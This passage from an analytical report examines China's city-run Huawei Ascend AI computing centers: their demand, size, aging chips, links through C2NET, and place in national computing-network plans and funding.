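The user counts are probably cumulative. Dalian's research teams and companies add up to 229, the same as the number of main accounts the center has opened, so the total may include customers who tried the service once and left. Most users must also be small. Hangzhou opened with 40 petaflops, and an equal split among 500 users would give each one less than a third of an Ascend 910. Even at 140 petaflops, the larger of its two reported expansion targets, each would have about one chip.

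Wuhan's best-known product is Zidong Taichu, a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation developed it with Huawei and a local institute, Wuhan AI Research. The first version appeared in 2021, and the third has a claimed 100 billion parameters, according to Hannas and colleagues. The center also hosts LuoJiaNet, a project by Wuhan University and Huawei to write software that interprets remote sensing images. Huawei had a part in both projects, so they are weaker evidence of demand than use by customers who could easily have chosen other chips. A better example may be BGI-Research, a life sciences institute that uses the AI center and the neighboring supercomputer to map gene activity across tissues.

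Much of the other work that CAICT describes is fine-tuning and inference. The Hangzhou center offers distilled versions of DeepSeek's models (smaller models trained to imitate a large one), which companies adapt for fields such as finance, medicine and manufacturing. The Lichuan center runs DeepSeek alongside Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. The Lichuan center's customers include government, media and car companies, and it hosts a tourism model that plans visitors' trips and writes marketing text for local businesses.

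CAICT also says a center in Nanjing has tuned and adapted more than 150 models, but this is probably the city's older center, not the Ascend one.

### Are the centers too small?

Helen Fang, head of industrial research at the bank HSBC, told Pan that some government-backed data centers were idle because they were too small for mainstream demand or too far from the biggest cities. Size is certainly a problem for pretraining. The arithmetic in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A 400-petaflops center like Wuhan's, at 40 percent MFU, delivers 1.6 × 10^17 useful operations per second. The run would take

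3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^17) ≈ 2.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 240 days, during which the center could serve nobody else. Shenzhen's 14,000 petaflops would need about a week at the same MFU.

A city center could suit most customers and still have little to do. The usual argument for these centers is that they don't have to pretrain large models. CAICT argues that around 100 petaflops is enough for inference and for fine-tuning models with up to about 10 billion parameters, and that 90 percent of training tasks are fine-tuning. This is a good defense of small centers, but the work may not fill them, because CAICT also estimates that pretraining takes 90 to 99 percent of the computing used to train large models.

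Fine-tuning a 10-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. A single server with eight Ascend 910s could finish the job in about 20 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed. Wuhan's 400 petaflops are equivalent to about 195 such servers. To keep them all busy with jobs of this size, each of the center's 400 companies would have to run more than 200 a year.

Inference is a steadier source of work, because an application needs computing for as long as people use it. Some applications also need a nearby data center to keep delays short. CAICT puts the acceptable delay for customer-service chat at about 50 milliseconds. But DeepSeek's models are open to anyone, so cloud companies can also offer them from larger and newer clusters.

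### Software and aging chips

Porting code from Nvidia's chips is an extra difficulty for Ascend centers. A former SenseTime manager told Pan that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or use foreign models needed Nvidia hardware. A model that does run on Ascend may run slowly at first. CAICT reports that Guangdong Telecom raised each chip's output to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its previous level by tuning DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on an Ascend cluster. A small operator without engineers to do this tuning might never get those gains.

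Software can't be the whole explanation, since Shenzhen booked most of a very large cluster that uses Ascend chips and Huawei's software. Software also matters much less to customers who only want answers from a model the center has already adapted.

A center's age probably affects which models it can run more than its size does. The original Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, needs at least five chips. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need at least 42 chips, or six servers, just to load. This may be why the largest of the six versions that the Chongqing center adapted has 70 billion parameters. Lichuan's center, which is much smaller but opened a year later, deployed every version.

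### Local demand and management

Many data centers stand idle because nobody nearby needed them. Pan reports that Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, warned in 2024 that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had expected government bodies and state-owned firms to be the buyers. Local governments also became concerned about returns. Reuters found 11 cancelled data center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025.

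This explanation fits remote western sites better than most of the Ascend cities. Wuhan, Chengdu and Hangzhou have many universities and technology companies, although those institutions and companies also have other suppliers. A remote center can find customers elsewhere, as Lichuan has by taking orders from companies in the Yangtze River Delta.

Demand for training also fell in early 2025. AIwire reports that smaller companies stopped pretraining their own models after DeepSeek released R1, and that many new data centers lost their main business as a result. City centers that mostly sold fine-tuning would have lost less business.

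Poor management can leave chips idle even where there is demand. Zheng pointed out that computing is scarce at busy hours and unused at others, but suppliers do not vary prices by time of day to even out demand. Finding customers is also harder than connecting machines. In Wuxi, near Shanghai, a city platform pools 3,555 petaflops from 20 computing centers with various owners. According to CAICT, it had served 17 companies in deals worth 23.99 million yuan. For each petaflops, that is about 6,700 yuan, roughly a twentieth of what the Xi'an center expected to earn in a year. The centers in Wuxi may sell most of their computing directly, but the platform had brought them few customers.

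### Has demand in 2026 filled the idle capacity?

By 2026, recent Ascend chips were scarce. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to Liang (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei used at least 1,000 of the chips to post-train V4-Pro, which means refining the model after pretraining. The job needed about 780 petaflops, nearly twice the capacity of the Wuhan center.

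In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) reported in July that demand from language models and AI agents had caused shortages of advanced capacity, while some lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused. She blamed incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand. City centers that still run their original chips from 2021 to 2023 almost certainly belong to the lower tiers.

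The city centers also face far more competition. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent Financial Cloud, told a conference covered by Yicai Global that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. But his company sells computing, and he put growth in computing rentals at only 62 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Rental growth is more relevant to the city centers because their business is renting out computing. If the 62 and 177 percent figures are comparable, the rental market grew much more slowly than total capacity. Owners of newer chips could also offer customers better machines.

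## What part do the centers play in China's national computing plans?

Planners intended the separate city centers to work as one public utility. A center with spare chips would take jobs from one that had none free, and users would not need to know which city did the work. In September 2021, for example, Xi'an's new center might have met Wuhan's excess demand without new hardware if the two had been linked. China Computing Net (C2NET, 中国算力网) was the first serious attempt to build such links between Ascend centers. The central government has since adopted the same idea on a much larger scale, and the city centers are only a small part of its plans.

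### C2NET

Peng Cheng Laboratory leads C2NET, a national AI computing network, with Huawei, which hosted the network's launch at a company conference in June 2022. The network joined AI centers and supercomputing sites in nine cities, including Beijing, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu, according to SHINE's *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts* (2022). It ran on Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng processors. A science ministry official called it the prototype for a national network that would supply AI like water or electricity. The Ascend centers in Hangzhou and Chengdu had opened in May 2022, but Beijing's did not open until February 2023, so the Beijing site in the network was either another facility or an early part of the center.

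To run a job remotely, a user submits a program through a shared portal and specifies the chips, software and time it needs. A scheduler checks which centers have suitable free capacity and picks one. The network then copies the data and program there, usually in a container that packages the program with the software it depends on. When the job finishes, the center returns the results and the operators settle the bill. *中国算力网* (2026), an article in a China Computer Federation magazine, describes C2NET's goal as unified, on-demand scheduling of different kinds of machines across the country.

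There is little public evidence of how much the centers share. SHINE gives no number of jobs or users. In April 2025, Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, said that C2NET had pooled "5 to 6 billion" of computing power (林, 2025, *“东数西算”开启算力消费新模式*), but the figure has no unit. Gao also said that 16,000 petaflops of capacity on Chinese chips was under construction. That is about eight times the total capacity of the eleven finished city centers in 2023, and most of it is probably the laboratory's own next machine.

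The published figures are better for a parallel network, the national supercomputing internet. It had served more than a million users and run 196 million jobs by the end of 2025, according to *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* (杨, 2026). An executive at Sugon, which runs the network's core site in Zhengzhou, told Xinhua that shifting work between centers had raised use across the network from under 50 percent to full (*“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察*, 2026). A sustained average of 100 percent is hard to believe, and Sugon has an interest in reporting high use. Still, the job count shows that a shared platform can attract many users, which C2NET's published figures do not.

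### What limits sharing

By the end of 2025, network delay between China's eight computing hubs, and from every province to the hubs, was under 20 milliseconds, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). A delay that short would not noticeably slow a fine-tuning job that runs for 20 hours, but a customer-service chatbot is more sensitive. If the acceptable delay is 50 milliseconds and a one-way trip takes 20, the round trip leaves 10 for the model to respond.

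Moving data can take much longer. A billion tokens of text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about half a minute. Ten terabytes of satellite images would take about 22 hours on the same connection, longer than many of the jobs that would use them. The Lichuan center avoids this delay because a satellite ground station next door, described in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026), can send it data directly. This is a good reason to have computing nearby, and it is unrelated to national capacity.

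Companies may also refuse to send their data elsewhere. 侯, 张 and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书* that sending production data over the public internet is neither safe nor efficient. Their laboratory, Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, develops network technology, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but a hospital or factory would clearly have reason to worry.

Could the centers pool their chips to train one large model? 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, describe training across several centers as a response to the difficulty of building enormous single clusters. On paper, the eleven Ascend centers could together train DeepSeek-V3 in about 50 days at 40 percent MFU, instead of the 240 days that Wuhan would need alone. But the centers would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. With 671 billion parameters at 16 bits, each full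 update is about 1,340 gigabytes, so sending it over a 400-gigabit link would take

1,340 × 8 ÷ 400 ≈ 27 seconds.

If the centers exchanged updates after every 63 million tokens, roughly the batch size that DeepSeek used, they would compute for only about 18 seconds between exchanges. The chips would be idle more than half the time. Engineers can compress the updates, send them less often or overlap them with computing, but each method adds complexity and some can make the model worse.

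Differences between chips are a further obstacle. C2NET avoided much of this problem at first because Huawei supplied the hardware for its AI centers, but a truly national network also has to include chips from Nvidia and Huawei's Chinese rivals. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was still looking for developers to build a system that could manage at least five centers with different types of chips. Its *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) set a 2026 deadline. Experts at a workshop summarized by 郭, 彭 and colleagues (2024) in *算力网* said that joining machines into one pool is only the first step, and that storage and networks also have to work as one system.

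The owners must then agree on a price. *从一度电到“一度算力”* (王 and 杨, 2026) reports that the AI cloud company 九章云极 sells a unit equal to 312 teraflops for one hour, modeled on the kilowatt-hour. By that measure, an hour on an Ascend 910 at 256 teraflops is worth about 0.82 units. But units of computing aren't interchangeable the way kilowatt-hours are, because a customer whose program runs at half speed on Ascend would need twice as many. Local subsidies also complicate trade. Chongqing's Yuzhong District subsidizes computing only on platforms it has approved, so a cheaper center elsewhere could still cost a local company more.

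### The national programs

The central government launched East Data, West Computing (东数西算) in 2022 to steer data centers toward eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where land and power are cheap. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) leads the program with other ministries. Seven of the fourteen cities and sites in the earlier table of Ascend centers are in hub regions: Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Chongqing. Wuhan and Xi'an, where the first two centers opened, are not. A center in a hub region may still be outside the program's ten designated clusters. For example, the Beijing region's cluster is in Zhangjiakou, well outside the capital.

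MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other government bodies, covers computing facilities nationwide. It set a 2025 target of more than 300 exaflops of computing, with 35 percent, or about 105 exaflops, for AI. China reported 788 exaflops of AI capacity by June 2025, so far above the target that the two figures probably use different number formats. The plan also encouraged local governments to provide affordable computing to small companies and research institutes, which the city centers were already supposed to do.

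The national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) is meant to bring all of this together. In April 2026, the Communist Party's Politburo made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. By July, a monitoring and scheduling platform covered about 70 percent of the country's AI computing, according to a Xinhua report on the network's first year under the new five-year plan. MIIT's separate marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and 2,000 products by September, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

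| Program | Who leads it | What it does | Are the city centers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2NET (2022) | Peng Cheng Laboratory with Huawei | Connects centers to share jobs | Some; nine cities at launch |
| East Data, West Computing (2022) | NDRC with other ministries | Steers new data centers to eight hub regions | Seven of fourteen are in hub regions |
| Action plan (2023) | MIIT with five other bodies | Sets targets and guidance through 2025 | Yes, as computing facilities |
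| National integrated computing network | NDRC coordinates; MIIT runs a national platform | Plans, connects, monitors and schedules computing | Eligible, but there is no public list of connected Ascend centers |

Monitoring a center is much easier than scheduling its work, because an operator can report that half its chips are free without accepting jobs from another city. In June 2026, the NDRC acknowledged that both the technology and the arrangements for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. Officials announced nationwide monitoring in September, but that did not mean they could send work to every center they monitored.

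C2NET is also only one of several competing networks. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告 (2025 年)* lists it beside the telecom operators' networks, local platforms and the supercomputing internet, and describes them as separate networks for different industries and regions. Users still had trouble finding computing power, moving work to it and using it well. Peng Cheng Laboratory seems to have recognized that it needed the operators. In April 2025, it set up a joint computing-network laboratory with China Telecom's cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, which announced the laboratory in *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025).

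### From building to control

The central government had encouraged construction, but by 2023 it was also trying to limit new building. The action plan called for closer review of new projects in areas where the average rack occupancy rate (上架率) was below 50 percent. This rate is a weak measure of demand because a rack full of idle servers still counts as occupied.

The criticism became much more direct in July 2025, when Xi Jinping asked a national conference on cities whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, in remarks that People's Daily published. He did not single out the Ascend centers, but they fit the pattern, since several cities had bought similar machines from the same supplier and hoped to attract the same kinds of companies. The following month, MIIT's vice minister said the ministry would guide local governments toward a sensible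 distribution of AI computing, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025).

Reuters reported the same July that the NDRC had begun a nationwide assessment of data centers. New projects faced tougher conditions, including a minimum level of use, and local governments could no longer take part in small ones. Reuters did not give the size limit, but a new 40-petaflop center, the size of Hangzhou's first phase, would almost certainly be small by recent standards.

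The government planned to sell surplus computing from existing centers. Reuters reported that MIIT was working with the three state telecom operators on a network that could sell unused computing from many owners. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) called for national, regional and industry platforms to connect the public computing of leading suppliers by 2026 and match supply with demand across owners, chip types and regions. It also called for most public computing nationwide to follow common connection standards by 2028.

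A national marketplace would help a center that has usable chips but too few local customers. It would do less for a center whose chips are too old, because customers could also find newer machines elsewhere. Cheaper power in the west is a modest advantage, and newer chips could easily make a bigger difference. Xinhua puts the price of renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A 300-petaflops center that draws 860 kilowatts and would otherwise pay 0.6 yuan would save about 1.9 million yuan a year, or 5 percent of the revenue that Xi'an expected.

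### Domestic chips and the 2-trillion-yuan plan

State funding increasingly comes with a requirement to buy Chinese chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported that government guidance required new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The Ascend centers already complied, so the cities could keep Huawei as their supplier, though Huawei still faced competition from other Chinese chipmakers. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chips passed a government security review, including models from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads.

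A much larger plan emerged in June 2026, when Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would operate most of the centers, and at least 80 percent of the technology would come from domestic suppliers. Most of the money would come from central government debt and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. The plan would connect scattered facilities by 2028, the same year as in MIIT's plan. Bloomberg's sources stressed that discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

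The amount may not be entirely new. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that in January 2025 officials had already projected that a plan for national data infrastructure would bring about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. However, that projection may have included more than data centers, and Bloomberg's report added who would pay for and operate them. Two trillion yuan is more than 1,500 times the announced cost of Tianjin's center.

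Later official statements confirm the network but not the budget. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building it. On 11 September, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an orderly layout, better scheduling and closer coordination with the power grid (周, 2026, *国务院常务会议研究算力网建设有关工作*). The central authorities' October guidelines also included the network. The published accounts of these decisions mention neither 2 trillion yuan nor an 80 percent share for domestic technology.

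If the plan goes ahead as Bloomberg described it, city governments will lose much of their role as builders. The central government would fund national operators, which could build on a larger scale than a district platform company can. In Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), MIIT's chief engineer described a future system with three levels: hubs, regions and the edge. An older city center could serve local customers at the regional level or run applications that need low latency. It would probably depend on an operator's platform to reach outside customers, and on that platform's rules for what it could charge.

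### The centers' share of national capacity

Even a generous estimate gives the city centers a tiny share of China's AI computing. If there were twenty of them with 300 petaflops each, more than most had at opening, they would total 6 exaflops:

6 ÷ 788 ≈ 0.8 percent

of the national capacity reported for June 2025. A year later, the national total was 2,185 exaflops, and their share would have fallen to less than 0.3 percent. At the average pace of that year, China added 6 exaflops of AI capacity about every day and a half.

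Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is far larger than all the city centers together, and it has also expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, about thirteen times a generous estimate of the combined capacity of twenty city centers. The campus cost an estimated $6.4 billion. The estimates are based partly on satellite images and cooling equipment, so they could be far off, but no plausible error would bring the campus down to the size of the city centers combined.

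Other sites are also far larger. One development in Qingyang, Gansu province, is designed for 108 exaflops, according to Xinhua. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is planning gigawatt-scale sites. One gigawatt could power more than a thousand centers like the 300-petaflops example above.

### An early market or scattered capacity?

The city centers may have mattered more to Ascend than their size suggests, because they brought Huawei early users. At C2NET's launch, Huawei said that Ascend and Kunpeng together had 2 million developers and 4,500 industry partners, but it did not say how many used Ascend or came through the centers. Running real customers' work could have helped Huawei improve its software before export controls pushed larger buyers toward Chinese chips.

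But the centers guaranteed Huawei only a small hardware market. In 2023, the eleven finished centers held roughly 7,600 accelerators in total, while one planned building at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000. Huawei could also have learned a lot from its own cloud and from Peng Cheng Laboratory's 4,096-chip machine, so the centers probably contributed far more through software and trained users than through sales.

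The less favorable interpretation is that the cities built scattered capacity that national policy later had to fix. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that construction by individual regions had created isolated "islands" of computing with different standards. This criticism only partly applies to the Ascend centers. They had similar chips and software, which probably made them easier to link than most Chinese data centers, and they began to connect through C2NET within about a year of Wuhan's opening.

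Linking the centers into a network could not solve their main problems, which were their small size, first-generation chips and weak demand for their services. The cities had also already chosen where to build and how much to buy before the centers were linked. An earlier national plan might have concentrated the same money in fewer places, but it might also have left Huawei with fewer local partners willing to try Ascend.
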